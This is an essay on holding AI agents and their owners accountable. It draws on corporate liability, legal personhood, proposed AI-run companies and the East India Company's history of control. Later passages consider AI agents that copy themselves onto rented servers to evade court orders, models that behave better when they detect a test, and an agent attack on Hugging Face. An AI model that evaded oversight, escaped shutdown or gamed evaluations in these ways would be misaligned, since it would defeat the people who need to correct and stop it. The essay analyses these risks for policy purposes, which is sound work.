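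People could also own the AI companies, directly or through their pensions. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge, who argues that owning capital does not preserve power in times of rapid change. English landowners started the industrial revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The warning is fair, but the landowners stayed rich for a long time, and many people would accept losing power if they stayed rich too.

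Pensioners are a harder case for the argument. Most no longer work and few serve in armies, but democratic states spend large sums on them. They vote, and younger people care about them and expect to grow old too. This suggests that people can do well without being needed if they have political rights. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among a majority whose work the state does need, and that nobody knows whether their rights would survive if the whole population were in their position. There is no historical example of such a population to settle the question.

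Weakening the hold of officials and soldiers can also have benefits, because people who are able to refuse bad orders may refuse good ones too. In the American South, local officials used their discretion for decades to stop Black citizens from voting, and an AI agent that simply applied the law would have registered them. Kulveit and colleagues accept that an automated state might have less corruption and better public services, but they worry that the people in charge will later change the law when nobody is left to object. This is a reason to keep people in the jobs where refusal matters most, such as policing and the army, even if AI takes over voter registration.

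Finally, people could use AI themselves. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI "delegates" that would follow complicated decisions on a person's behalf and argue for her interests. A citizen who can't read a thousand-page bill could have an agent read it and tell her how it would affect her. Delegates would help if government became too complicated for people to follow. They would help less if government stopped needing people, since it could still ignore well-informed citizens who had nothing to withhold. They would probably be most useful early on, while governments still need people's work and taxes and people can use that leverage to get protections into law.

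## Can AI agents be held responsible in the way corporations are?

On 6 March 1987, the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Water flooded the car deck, the ship capsized within minutes, and 193 people died. The assistant bosun, whose job was to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The chief officer should have checked that they were shut, but he had gone up to the bridge. The captain could not see the doors from there, and he assumed they were shut because nobody had told him otherwise. Captains had asked the company for warning lights showing whether the doors were open, but managers had dismissed the request.

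An official inquiry criticised all three men, but it also found terrible safety procedures throughout the company, which was, in words that List quotes, "infected with the disease of sloppiness". Prosecutors charged the company and seven people with manslaughter. The judge accepted that a company could commit manslaughter, but under English law at the time it was guilty only if somebody senior enough to count as its "directing mind" was guilty too. The prosecution could not prove this of anyone, and the court could not combine several people's failings into one crime. In 1990 the judge told the jury to acquit the company and the five most senior defendants, and the case collapsed.

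If one man had owned, managed and sailed the ferry and made all these mistakes himself, he would very probably have gone to prison. AI agents may cause similar disasters, but some of the decisions behind them would not be made by any person.

### Responsibility gaps

A responsibility gap arises when an agent does harm and people bear less responsibility for it than one person would bear for doing the same thing. List adapts this idea from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, who also requires that the agent itself be too limited to bear responsibility, or at least that nobody treat it as responsible. A hurricane that kills people leaves no responsibility gap because it isn't an agent.

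When a company leaves such a gap, List proposes holding the company itself responsible, for example by taking some of its assets or its permission to operate. British law has since moved in this direction. Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, a jury can convict a company because of how its senior managers organised its work, without finding any of them guilty of manslaughter.

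Blaming the company doesn't excuse the people in it. List thinks they are responsible as far as they played one of three roles, and he applies the same roles to the people around an AI system:

| Role | In a ferry company | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Enacting | Crew and managers who knowingly and willingly carry out its actions | Someone who knowingly and willingly operates the agent |
| Authorising | Directors, owners and regulators | Owners, providers and regulators |
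| Designing | Founders and whoever wrote the procedures | Developers, manufacturers and policymakers |

The ship's cook also helped to keep the ferry running, but he played none of these roles in its leaving with the doors open.

Suppose that an AI agent decides when a ferry may leave. It has learned from thousands of departures that the crew nearly always shut the doors in time, so it stops waiting for confirmation. The developer tested the agent carefully, the company monitored its record and the regulator approved it. One night the crew don't shut the doors, and the agent lets the ferry leave with them open.

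Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that the makers and operators of learning machines cannot be responsible for behaviour they are unable to predict. Christian List doubts that unpredictability alone is an excuse. He seems right, since people who put an unpredictable system in charge of a crowded ferry have chosen to take a risk. But even if we blame each of them as much as they deserve, the total blame may be less than if a human officer had stopped checking the doors.

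### When is an agent fit to be held responsible?

It would be convenient to blame the AI agent for the rest, but it would be just as convenient to blame a hurricane. List therefore gives three conditions that an agent has to meet:

- Moral agency: it can judge whether its choices are right or wrong, and respond appropriately to those judgements.
- Knowledge: it has the information it needs to make such judgements, or reasonable access to it.
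- Control: it has the control it needs to choose between its options.

The ferry company seems to have met all three. Its managers could judge that a warning light was worth fitting, captains had told them about the problem, and they could have paid for the light. The AI agent in the example had control, because it could have delayed the departure, and access to the relevant knowledge, because it could have asked the crew about the doors.

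Moral agency is harder to establish. The agent would have to be able to recognise that saving a few minutes doesn't justify risking the passengers' lives, and to wait for that reason. An agent that waited only because its instructions said so would be much safer than the one in the example, but it would not be a moral agent in List's sense. He wrote in 2021 that existing systems did not yet meet the conditions, but that a future one could in principle. Today's AI agents can discuss the ethics of ferry safety, but it remains hard to tell how far the reasons they give affect what they do.

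List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if they are fit to be held responsible or their legal representatives take full responsibility. He would put a similar condition on powerful organisations. Society would decide which settings count as high-stakes, and could require assets or insurance to pay for any harm. If nobody can build a moral agent but people still want to use the system, he suggests strict liability, which makes owners or operators pay for harm even if they were not at fault. He also mentions Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka's proposal for an "ethical black box", which would record what a system sensed and did, like the flight recorder on an aircraft. These measures are meant to stop people from handing a risky decision to a machine and then escaping liability because "the algorithm did it".

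Under these rules, the ferry company could use its AI agent as soon as somebody agreed to pay for any accidents. As long as nobody knows how to build a moral agent, List's proposal is in practice only a rule about who pays for them.

### Who should pay?

Da Silva, in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects both to requiring AI systems to be moral agents and to making somebody else liable. The requirement could keep very useful systems off the market. Suppose doctors miss 100 of every 1,000 tumours and an AI system misses 50. The system helps patients whether or not it can tell right from wrong, and regulators can check its results and withdraw it if they get worse.

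List would allow this system under strict liability, but Da Silva thinks that would be unfair. The responsibility gap exists only because nobody is fully responsible for the harm, so making the developer or the hospital pay in full holds them more responsible than they deserve. In the example, the developer would have to pay for 50 missed tumours even though its system had found 50 that doctors would have missed. Da Silva thinks the unfairness is worse when the harm is enormous, as in a mistaken military strike, and knows of no plausible case of strict liability for harm on that scale. But nuclear power may be one, because international treaties make the operator of a nuclear plant liable for an accident regardless of fault, though usually only up to a limit.

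Da Silva's alternative for medicine is no-fault insurance, which would compensate injured patients without holding anyone liable. This differs less from strict liability than it sounds, because a developer that faces strict liability can raise its prices. Suppose the 1,000 tumours turn up in 100,000 scans, and each of the 50 patients whose tumour the system missed receives £200,000. The total is £10 million, or £100 a scan. Hospitals would pay much of this either way, through a higher price or an insurance premium. The more important difference is that strict liability lets the developer pay less when its system makes fewer mistakes, which no-fault insurance does only if the premium depends on the system's record.

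Da Silva also doubts that AI systems are enough like companies for List's argument to work. When a company causes harm, some people have already agreed to take on legal responsibility for it, and the company's structure makes some members more responsible than others. Nobody has a comparable relationship to an AI system. Its programmers may lose contact with it after the sale while it goes on learning, and the hospital that bought it may not notice every change. The law could require somebody to accept liability before the system goes on sale, but the obvious candidate is the company that developed it, and that would be ordinary corporate responsibility.

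List could accept much of this, because he explicitly allows people to take on the liability. The point about losing contact applies more to models that anybody can download and modify than to models that developers run on their own servers, where they can watch how customers use a model and change or withdraw it within hours.

There may also be a way to compensate victims that doesn't depend on moral agency. An anonymous referee pointed out to List that courts judge negligence by comparing a person's conduct with an objective standard. Employers also have to pay for their employees' negligence at work, even if the employers did nothing wrong. A court could therefore decide that an AI agent had acted less carefully than a reasonable ship's officer, and make the ferry company pay.

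This would compensate victims but would not establish guilt. After the Zeebrugge disaster, families could claim money from the ferry company, but prosecutors failed to convict anyone. A system that only requires compensation treats every death as a business expense, which is acceptable for some accidents but not when a company has ignored warnings from its own captains.

### Are companies responsible in the first place?

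List and Da Silva both accept that companies can be responsible for what they do. The philosophers Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä (2019) deny that either robots or collective agents are morally responsible. They argue that robots are not responsible because of how they get their values. Suppose somebody secretly brainwashes a woman overnight, so that she wakes up with the values of a thief. She may still reason well, but it seems wrong to blame her for stealing, because the values she acts on are not her own. A robot is always in her position, since engineers gave it its values. If this is right, making robots reason better won't make them responsible.

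List can't easily dismiss the example, because he also says that brainwashed people don't bear full responsibility. But he could reply that brainwashing is bad because it overrides values the woman already had, and a new robot has none to override. Children don't choose their first values either, and we still hold them responsible when they grow up. One difference is that children meet other people, have experiences their parents didn't plan, and sometimes reject what their parents taught them. An AI agent might need something like this before its values could count as its own, though developers have good reasons not to let an agent rewrite its values freely.

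The argument is less convincing about companies. A company's later members bring values that its founders did not give them, and can use those values to change the company. If so, one could hold companies responsible but not AI agents without contradiction.

### What the law says now

A court can fine a company without settling any of this because the company is a legal person, which an AI agent currently is not. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) report in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that wherever the law has ruled on the matter, it treats AI systems as objects, like cars and dogs. Objects have no rights or duties, so when one causes harm, courts look for a responsible person, such as the dog's owner or the car's manufacturer. Naming an object in a lawsuit doesn't make it a legal person. The United States government once brought a case against 422 casks of wine, but only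 so that the court could decide who should have them.

Businesses have occasionally tried to blame their AI systems. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, California law has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. Chesterman notes that the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that most American states have adopted, similarly validates contracts made by software without treating the software as a person.

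Some American states have gone further and ruled out personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Utah's law also covers plants, animals, land, weather and bodies of water, so legislators were probably at least as concerned with rivers and lakes as with AI. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also prevent AI systems from owning property or managing companies.

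In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they cause. The roboticist Noel Sharkey objected that manufacturers were trying to escape responsibility for their machines. The Commission never proposed such a law, and in 2020 the Parliament declared that AI systems have no legal personality.

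List thinks AI systems should get legal personhood only if this would serve people and other beings that matter for their own sake. A university, for example, can own buildings and employ staff because this helps it educate people, not because the university itself matters morally. He suspects that systems with limited autonomy don't pass this test, but that more capable ones might. He also thinks a legal status for AI would not excuse the people involved, any more than a company's legal status excuses its directors. Chesterman thinks most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons, but that none has to and all should refrain for now.

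The bans in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah don't obviously stop people from setting up an ordinary company and letting AI agents run it, because the company would be the legal person. Company law may be a bigger obstacle. Delaware, for example, requires directors to be human beings. But Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations that make their decisions through software.

### A company for AI agents

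*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company designed for AI agents to run. It begins with the problem of identifying which agent did something. In an example set in 2030, a man lets an AI agent speed up his home internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself, consults a model from another company and sends a cluster of cheap models to examine nearby networks. Three months later, the FBI arrives because his home has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The cheap models no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the connection.

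Connecting an AI agent's action to a person gives the agent what Arbel and colleagues call a thin identity. A thick identity means sorting AI agents into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty affects the unit that did the harm. Arbel and colleagues use identical twins, Anna and Betty, to show why this is difficult. If people always punish Anna for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, Betty has no reason to behave better. But if both twins are happy as long as either gets what she wants, punishing only one of them is no use. Copies of an AI agent could be like the twins in either case, and it is hard to tell which from the outside.

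Arbel and colleagues think the law will need some way to influence AI agents directly, in addition to a thin identity that lets a court make the owner pay. They point out that employers can't prevent everything their employees do. If a shop assistant murders a customer, it may be right to hold the shop liable, but it would be absurd if the law could do nothing to the murderer. Arbel and colleagues think AI agents will similarly do harm that their owners could not reasonably have prevented.

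Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal person that people would own and AI agents would run. A public register would list the owners. The owner would give a managing agent a secret digital key, and anything the agent signed with it would count as the company's act. The manager could give other agents limited permissions, for example to inspect a network without changing it, or to spend up to $100. A bank or supplier would check each signature and permission against the register before doing business.

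This would help in the case of the shopkeeper whose AI agent was supposed to reorder paper but signed a five-year warehouse lease. The landlord's computer would check the agent's permissions, which would cover only buying paper, and the lease would not go through. If the managing agent had carelessly given that agent permission to sign leases, the A-corp would owe the rent. Either way, nobody would have to argue about what authority the agent seemed to have.

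The register gives each A-corp a thin identity. Arbel and colleagues expect a thick identity to develop from the agents' need for money and computing power, without which they can't pursue any goal. A managing agent that shared its key with an agent with different goals could lose everything the company owned, so it would have a strong reason to share the key only with agents it trusted. An A-corp that shared its key with the wrong agents would tend to run out of money and disappear. The A-corps that survived would mostly have coherent goals and respond to fines, even though nobody had looked inside the models to identify those goals.

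They would eventually make registration compulsory for AI agents that act in public. Customers might refuse to deal with an unregistered agent, but a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car has no say in which AI system was driving it. Some people, such as buyers of illegal goods, would also prefer not to know whom they were dealing with.

### Would the penalties work?

Arbel and colleagues point out that the scheme only requires AI agents to act in ways that tend to achieve their goals, not to feel fear or regret. But the agents do have to keep the same goals long enough for a future fine to make a difference. Some agents have pursued a goal through many obstacles, while the one that rejoined the attack on Hugging Face changed course after a single message. Bankruptcy might remove A-corps with erratic managers over time, but each could do a lot of damage first.

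A fine also can't take more than the company has. Suppose an A-corp owns $50,000 and its managing agent sees a chance to make $30,000 by a fraud that would cost other people $1 million. If the authorities have a 30 per cent chance of finding out and taking everything the company owns, the expected loss is only $15,000, which is less than the gain. If the company had $1 million to lose, the expected loss would be $300,000, and the fraud would no longer be worth committing. The scheme therefore depends on A-corps having enough money or insurance to cover the harm they might do.

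Limited liability makes this harder. Arbel and colleagues would give it to the owners of A-corps, at least at first, to encourage people to use them. They rely on courts to remove this protection when a company has too little capital or is a front for fraud, but one case they cite suggests that courts may not always do so. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian in New York sued over an accident with a taxi. The man behind the business had split it among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held that this was not enough to make him pay personally.

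It would be much easier to divide a business among ten thousand A-corps, since none of them would need an office or staff. Arbel and colleagues reply that registration fees and capital requirements would discourage this. They also want courts to be stricter with owners of A-corps than they have been with owners of ordinary companies, and would accept unlimited liability if experience showed it was necessary. But a thinly funded A-corp could do serious harm before then, so starting with compulsory insurance would be more sensible.

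The owner can also weaken the penalties by taking all the profits out of a successful A-corp or closing it down. Arbel and colleagues admit this, and suggest that a sensible owner might let the agents spend some of the money on their own goals, as a kind of salary. Otherwise the agents would have little of their own to lose, and the fines would mainly influence the owner, as they do now.

### The people behind the company

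Chesterman rejects the comparison with corporations because a corporation's decisions trace back to people. He worries that legal personality for AI would let manufacturers escape liability. If an autonomous car became a legal person, its manufacturer could tell victims to claim their damages from the car. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant had warned in *Of, For, and By the People* (2017) that such a claim would be useless if the car owned nothing. They concluded that personhood for AI would be morally unnecessary and would give people a way to avoid liability.

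A-corps answer part of this objection, since they would have assets and registered owners. Chesterman himself allows that governments could create corporate structures for AI systems if they needed to, as long as any limit on liability was transparent and followed the rules for other companies. He would rather start with traceable code, strict duties of oversight and financial security against possible harms. Most of this is compatible with what Arbel and colleagues want. The two sides mainly disagree about whether the law should try to influence AI agents as well as the people who use them.

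Chesterman also discusses a Roman arrangement that resembles the A-corp, in which a slave could trade with a fund called a *peculium* despite not being a legal person. The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo calls this a sort of "proto-limited liability company". Chesterman thinks discarded laws about slavery are not the best basis for a modern proposal. But the example shows that an agent can do business with a separate fund without being a legal person, so there may be a simpler way to get some of the benefits of an A-corp.

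In a May 2026 blog post, *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson gives a more political reason to reject personhood for AI. She argues that if people gave responsibility to anything they could manufacture and quickly copy, it would become "just a vector of power for capital". Someone with enough money could produce as many legal persons as they liked. She adds that corporations aren't people either.

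Rich people can already set up as many companies as they want, so Bryson's argument partly applies today. But a company still has to find people to file a thousand lawsuits or campaign in a thousand towns, whereas an A-corp would not. The rights that came with an A-corp's legal status would therefore matter a great deal. List cites *Citizens United*, in which the US Supreme Court gave corporations broad rights to free speech, including through spending, and asks whether AI systems should have the same rights. A legislature that wanted A-corps to pay for their accidents could let them own property and defend lawsuits without letting them pay for political advertising. But US courts might reject that restriction if A-corps counted as corporations.

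The ferry case makes it hard to accept Chesterman's claim that we can trace a corporation's decisions to people, at least if that means finding somebody guilty. In some ways an A-corp would be easier to investigate. Its records would show which agent had allowed the ship to sail and who had authorized it to decide, whereas the captain of the *Herald* had to guess whether the doors were shut. But the 1987 inquiry could question the crew, the captains who had asked for warning lights and the managers who had ignored those requests. If AI agents had done all those jobs, the owner might be the only person left to question, and he could truthfully say that he had never heard about the doors.

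## What brought the power of states and corporations under control, and would it work on AI agents?

Fines and lawsuits usually follow a disaster, but people have also found ways to limit beforehand what states and corporations may do, and to take power back from them. David Runciman thinks societies must make the checks they apply to governments and corporations relevant to AI, according to the notice of a lecture he gave in Munich, TUM's *Digital Democracies lecture series hosts David Runciman* (2024). Some of those checks were useless for decades because the people who could have applied them were making money from the government or corporation they were supposed to check.

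### Five ways to control an artificial agent

The founders of a company or a state can write its purpose and powers into a charter or constitution. Written limits make it safer only if somebody enforces them, but even without enforcement they give people a standard for recognizing abuses of power. If a port authority with the right to charge ships for mooring starts taxing fishermen's houses, the fishermen can object that it has no right to, even if they can't stop it.

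Members or citizens can choose who runs the organisation and remove them later. Voters sometimes choose badly, so elections don't guarantee safe government. Elections matter more for legitimacy, because the people who have to obey helped choose who gives the orders. Shareholders' votes do less for a company's legitimacy, since the people it affects most, such as the neighbours of a chemical plant, usually have no vote.

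Rival powers, such as courts, a second chamber of parliament or competing firms, mainly stop any one body from doing whatever it likes. They also help with legitimacy, because someone with a complaint against a ministry can go to a judge the minister doesn't control.

Auditors and parliamentary committees can find problems before they become disasters. They also make those in charge explain themselves, and without an explanation it is hard to judge whether people in power deserve to be obeyed.

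As a last resort, a court or a legislature can dissolve a company, and voters can remove a government, though ending a state usually takes a war or a revolution. Those who can lose power for misusing it hold it more like trustees than like owners.

Hobbes would have rejected most of these controls for his sovereign, who is not a party to the covenant and so cannot break it. Constitutional states therefore depart from his design, but for a long time they let some corporations govern people with very little state control.

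### The East India Company

On 31 December 1600, Queen Elizabeth I made a group of London merchants "one body corporate and politick" with a monopoly of English trade with the East Indies. The extract in *Charter of the East India Company* gives public purposes for the grant, including the honour of the nation, the wealth of its people and the growth of its shipping and trade. The charter did not explicitly allow the company to wage war, which its Dutch rival was allowed to do. According to *Founding of the English East India Company and early settlements*, the grant was for 15 years, and the Crown could end it on two years' notice if it proved harmful to the state.

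The company began with a purpose, an expiry date and a provision for dissolving it. The expiry date was removed first, when a permanent charter replaced the original in 1609, as *English East India Company (EIC)* records. In 1661 Charles II gave the company the right to make war on non-Christian rulers.

The Crown could still dissolve the East India Company, and in February 1693 the House of Commons resolved to ask William III to do so, with three years' warning. According to an account from the period, reproduced by Linguistic DNA, the company's "great Opposition" had obstructed the Commons' attempt to settle the trade by law. The king did not dissolve it. Parliament instead tried to check the company with a rival, which it set up in 1698, but the old company bought a large share of the new one and the two merged about ten years later.

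Half a century later, the company became a government. Its victories at Plassey in 1757 and Buxar in 1764 gave it control of the revenues of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, according to UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company*. Banglapedia's *Board of Control* says that the company set up its state in Bengal without Parliament's formal assent, and that Parliament left it unsupervised until 1773. During the famine of 1769–70, company officials kept collecting land revenue. An often-quoted estimate is that ten million people died, though some historians think far fewer did.

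The company's shareholders could have stopped this, since they elected its 24 directors every year, but they wanted dividends. The people of Bengal had no vote. Parliament was also a poor check, because the company had agreed to pay the government £400,000 a year and many members of parliament owned its shares. The historian William Dalrymple, speaking from memory in Indian Link's *‘Company’ Raj vs the British Raj*, estimated that a quarter of them did, rising to perhaps 40 per cent by 1770.

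When the East India Company ran out of money after a financial crisis in 1772, Parliament lent it enough to survive, and in return the company had to recognise the British state's ultimate authority over its territories. The Regulating Act of 1773 put a governor-general and a council of four in charge of those territories and banned officials from taking presents. The act drew on the findings of a secret Commons committee that had investigated the company. But Milestone Documents' *British Regulating Act* describes the result as a compromise, because the prime minister, Lord North, was also under the influence of members with large stakes in the company.

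The new arrangement worked badly, partly because the council could outvote the governor-general. In 1784 Parliament created the Board of Control, six government appointees who monitored and directed the company's policies. From 1793 Parliament also renewed the company's charter for only twenty years at a time, and at each renewal it took away some of the company's powers or privileges. The company lost its last monopoly, on the China tea trade, in 1833.

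None of this stopped the East India Company's conquests. By 1856, according to UK Parliament's *East India Company and Raj 1785-1858*, the company or its local allies ruled the whole subcontinent up to the Himalayas, and much of Burma. Indians rose against the company in 1857, and its army put down the revolt with great brutality. The Crown took over the company's territories and army the next year.

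| Correction | Years after Plassey | What had already happened |
|---|---|---|
| Regulating Act, 1773 | 16 | Unsupervised rule in Bengal, famine, near-bankruptcy |
| Board of Control, 1784 | 27 | A decade of conflict inside the new government of Bengal |
| Crown takeover, 1858 | 101 | Conquest of most of India, the revolt and its suppression |
| Dissolution, 1874 | 117 | The company had already lost its territories and army |

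The corrections came too late, and their aim was also narrow. Each made the East India Company answer more to Parliament, which no Indian could vote for. In 1858 the British state, also an artificial agent, replaced the company as the ruler of India, and Indians had authorised neither. Controlling a power holder can therefore make it more useful to whoever controls it without giving it any right to rule.

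### Would the same controls work on AI agents?

A founding grant could work better for an AI agent than it did for the company. A charter has no effect until somebody enforces it, whereas software can block an action before it happens. For example, a shopkeeper's agent could have permission to buy paper but not to sign a lease. But a general-purpose model has no particular purpose, so somebody has to write a separate grant for each use. Permissions have to cover the means as well as the end. The East India Company's purpose was trade, and its officials could defend a good deal of conquest as protecting trade.

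*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes that an AI system's authority to make decisions should expire unless somebody renews it. Parliament won real concessions from the East India Company when its twenty-year charter came up for renewal, but it could hardly refuse to renew, because Bengal would have had no government if the charter had lapsed in 1793. *The Digital Gorilla* describes a similar problem with AI, where organisations redesign their procedures around a system until removing it would be very disruptive. An expiry date is a credible threat only if the organisation keeps people, or another system, able to take over the work. Twenty years would also be far too long for an AI system, since developers replace their models so often that a permission might need renewing with every major update.

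Control by members is harder to copy, because an AI agent has no members. Its owner can correct it, but may benefit from what it does, as the company's shareholders did. Suppose a city uses AI agents to decide who gets public housing. The city saves money, but applicants are harmed by the agents' mistakes. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues suggest letting communities veto a system after an assessment of its likely effects, which would give the applicants at least some say. A local veto wouldn't help against an agent that reached people over the internet from elsewhere.

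Governments could use AI agents from different developers to check each other, and courts could hear appeals against an agent's decisions. Copies of one model are poor checks on each other because they may share the same faults. A government is also a poor check on a developer it depends on for defence or much of its tax revenue, much as members of parliament who owned company shares were poor judges of the company.

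AI agents ought to be much easier to inspect than the East India Company was. A letter from Calcutta could take six months to reach London, so the directors might hear about a war after it was over. An AI agent can record every message as it sends it. Inspectors can also run an agent through thousands of invented cases before anyone gives it power, which nobody could do with a governor-general. But a record of what an agent did doesn't establish why it did it, and some models may behave better when they detect a test. There would also be far too much for a team of inspectors to read, so they would probably need AI systems to go through the records, and would then have to decide how far to trust those systems.

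### Making companies answer for their models

The main new laws on the most capable AI models put duties on developers, not on AI agents. The European Union's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the market to document it and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Illinois SB 315 also regulates developers.

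It makes sense that these laws control AI agents through companies, which are artificial agents too. A company has an address, money and directors whom a court can question, and it can change or withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers. Parliament likewise regulated the East India Company rather than each of its clerks. The reporting deadlines are much shorter than the sixteen years between Plassey and the Regulating Act, but they help only if the developer notices the incident and admits to it.

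Publishing a safety plan also adds some legitimacy, because outsiders can criticise it and point out when the developer departs from it. But the developer writes the plan and the government only requires its publication, whereas the London merchants had to get their charter from the queen.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues object that the AI Act treats AI as a product and sorts systems by what people use them for, so scrutiny comes after a developer has settled the design. This criticism fits much of the act, but it fits the duties on general-purpose models less well, because those apply however the model is eventually used.

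The penalties vary a great deal. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for developers of general-purpose models. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the European maximum would be $600 million, while New York's $3 million would equal about 80 minutes of turnover.

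### When the owner has lost control, or is the danger

Suppose an AI agent copies itself onto rented computers in another country and pays the rent with money it earns online. A court can fine the developer for letting this happen, but the fine won't stop the agent. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI was running the agents, so it had the means to stop them once it knew what they were doing. With a runaway agent, the company renting out the computers and the bank handling the payments may be the only ones who can stop it. Laws on developers aren't mainly about either of them.

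The East India Company's directors in London struggled to control their men in Bengal, so Parliament put somebody with authority on the spot. For AI agents, this would mean requiring firms that rent out computers to know who their customers are and to shut down an agent when a court orders it. Models that anyone can download are harder to control this way, because users can run them on their own machines without going through a rental firm.

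The other gap appears when a model's owner intends to misuse it. Laws that rely on a developer to test its models and report the results work tolerably well if the developer is merely careless, because having to test and report makes it take more care, but they work badly if its executives want to use a very capable model to gain power for themselves. The executives could keep the model inside the company, tell the regulator as little as possible and lobby against tighter rules, as the East India Company did. Regulators would then need a right to enter and inspect without waiting for a report, and they would still depend heavily on employees willing to tell them where to look.

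If the dangerous owner is a state, there may be no regulator above it. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues point out that governments tend to expand their powers in emergencies and keep them afterwards, and that AI makes surveillance much easier to expand. They recommend laws that automatically end emergency systems after a set time, and independent boards that can withdraw permission for those systems. Both would help against a government that still obeys its own laws. Runciman worries that whoever controls a machine could silence people by telling them that the computer disagrees. A government used to doing this might also ignore an independent board.

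### AI as a fourth power

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues think current laws have a more basic problem. In their view, some AI systems now hold power themselves, so AI belongs beside people, the state and enterprises as a fourth "societal actor". They call it the Digital Gorilla because everyone else has to make space for it. Under their test, something is an actor if others have to arrange their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions and can't easily bypass it. It doesn't have to be conscious or a legal person. A bank's fraud-detection system that freezes accounts passes the test, but a market doesn't, because it only adds up what many separate actors do.

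They then ask which actors can check which others. People can refuse to use an AI system, a company can restrict its training data, and the state can ban it, while AI can weaken the state by moving faster than regulators. Their remedy borrows from James Madison, who helped design the American constitution so that no part of government could dominate the rest. Local vetoes and competition between public, private and open-source developers would spread power, and national bodies with the right to demand documents would hold the system together. AI could be barred altogether from some decisions, such as criminal sentences and asylum claims.

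This approach catches a problem that regulating one company at a time can miss. A government could become unable to decide anything without AI summaries, even if every developer obeyed the law and every ministry had good reasons for using the summaries.

But the test is too broad. One of their examples is the algorithm that the British government used to grade pupils in 2020, after the pandemic cancelled exams. It marked down pupils from disadvantaged schools. The algorithm had no goals, so it was not an intentional agent in List and Pettit's sense. Officials chose it, and the government replaced it with teachers' assessments after a public outcry. Calling the algorithm an actor draws attention away from the officials.

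Madison's idea also fits AI less well than it fits a parliament. He expected ambitious people in each branch of government to defend its powers, and each branch had a constitutional right to those powers. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues say that AI's legitimacy is borrowed from the people and institutions that delegate decisions to it. If that is right, nobody owes AI a share of power, and those who delegated decisions to it may take them back. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues could answer that they are describing where power lies, not saying that AI has a right to it. In that case, the balance that matters is still between people, companies and governments, each of which may use AI against the others.

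Several of their proposals already work that way. One would require whoever deploys an AI system to act in the interests of the people it affects, much as directors have duties to shareholders. They leave open who should be held responsible when an AI system's decision causes harm, so their scheme looks more like an addition to the laws on developers than a replacement.

### Does dissolving a company switch off its AI?

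*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) argues that because governments create corporations and can dissolve them, the power to dissolve a company run by AI agents "is an off-switch for the corporation, one which is already in place".

They say this in passing, as their main subject is future AI systems that might qualify as natural persons, with rights that a state has to recognise and can't simply revoke. They don't think today's language models qualify. But they argue that the law could require an off-switch even for a system that did, as long as switching it off meant suspending it and storing its weights and current state. That would be closer to quarantine or pre-trial detention than to execution. A kill-switch, which destroys the system, would be much harder to justify. The difference matters for legitimacy as well as for the system, because a court can reverse a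 mistaken suspension.

Governments can't switch off a company as easily as Alexander and Simon suggest. In the Dartmouth case, New Hampshire couldn't even add trustees to a college without breaking the college's charter. American states responded by reserving the right to change later charters, but forcing a company to dissolve still usually means going to court and proving fraud or some other abuse. The power to dissolve a company may also go unused for a long time if the company has powerful supporters. The House of Commons asked the king to dissolve the East India Company 181 years before it ceased to exist.

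An order dissolving an AI company would end its legal existence without deleting its software. A liquidator would ordinarily sell the company's assets to pay its creditors. The model might well be the most valuable of those assets, and a buyer could have the same agents working again within a week.

The Crown took over the East India Company's army in 1858. Thousands of the company's European soldiers objected and took their discharge instead of serving the Crown. An AI model normally can't refuse to work for a new owner.

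Dissolution stops an ordinary company because its staff won't work for long without pay. AI agents don't need wages, but they need computers, which somebody has to pay for. If banks and computer-rental firms checked a public register before dealing with an AI-run company, as in the A-corp proposal, removing the company from the register would cut off its money and computers, which would stop agents that relied on honest suppliers.

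Court orders are less effective against AI agents that can copy themselves. If an order makes 990 of a company's 1,000 employees stop work, the remaining ten can't do much. But if the company consists of 1,000 copies of an AI agent and ten keep running on a server the order doesn't reach, those ten have all the skills of the original thousand and can make new copies as soon as they find computers to run them on.

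A judge trying to stop a dangerous agent would have to decide whether a copy on another server is the same agent. Alexander and Simon can leave that question open, because their argument only requires that a pause on the system's own machine doesn't kill it. If the judge's order names a company, the agent can carry on under another company's name. If it covers every copy of the model, it also stops thousands of harmless agents, including ones that book flights or check contracts. A narrower order could cover any agent with the same model, instructions and stored memory, wherever it runs. That would be fairer, but somebody could get round it by changing the instructions slightly.

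Such orders would work best on a model that one developer keeps on its own computers, where a regulator could find the copies and check that they had stopped. If the developer has already released the model for anyone to download, a court could dissolve the developer without stopping any of the copies.
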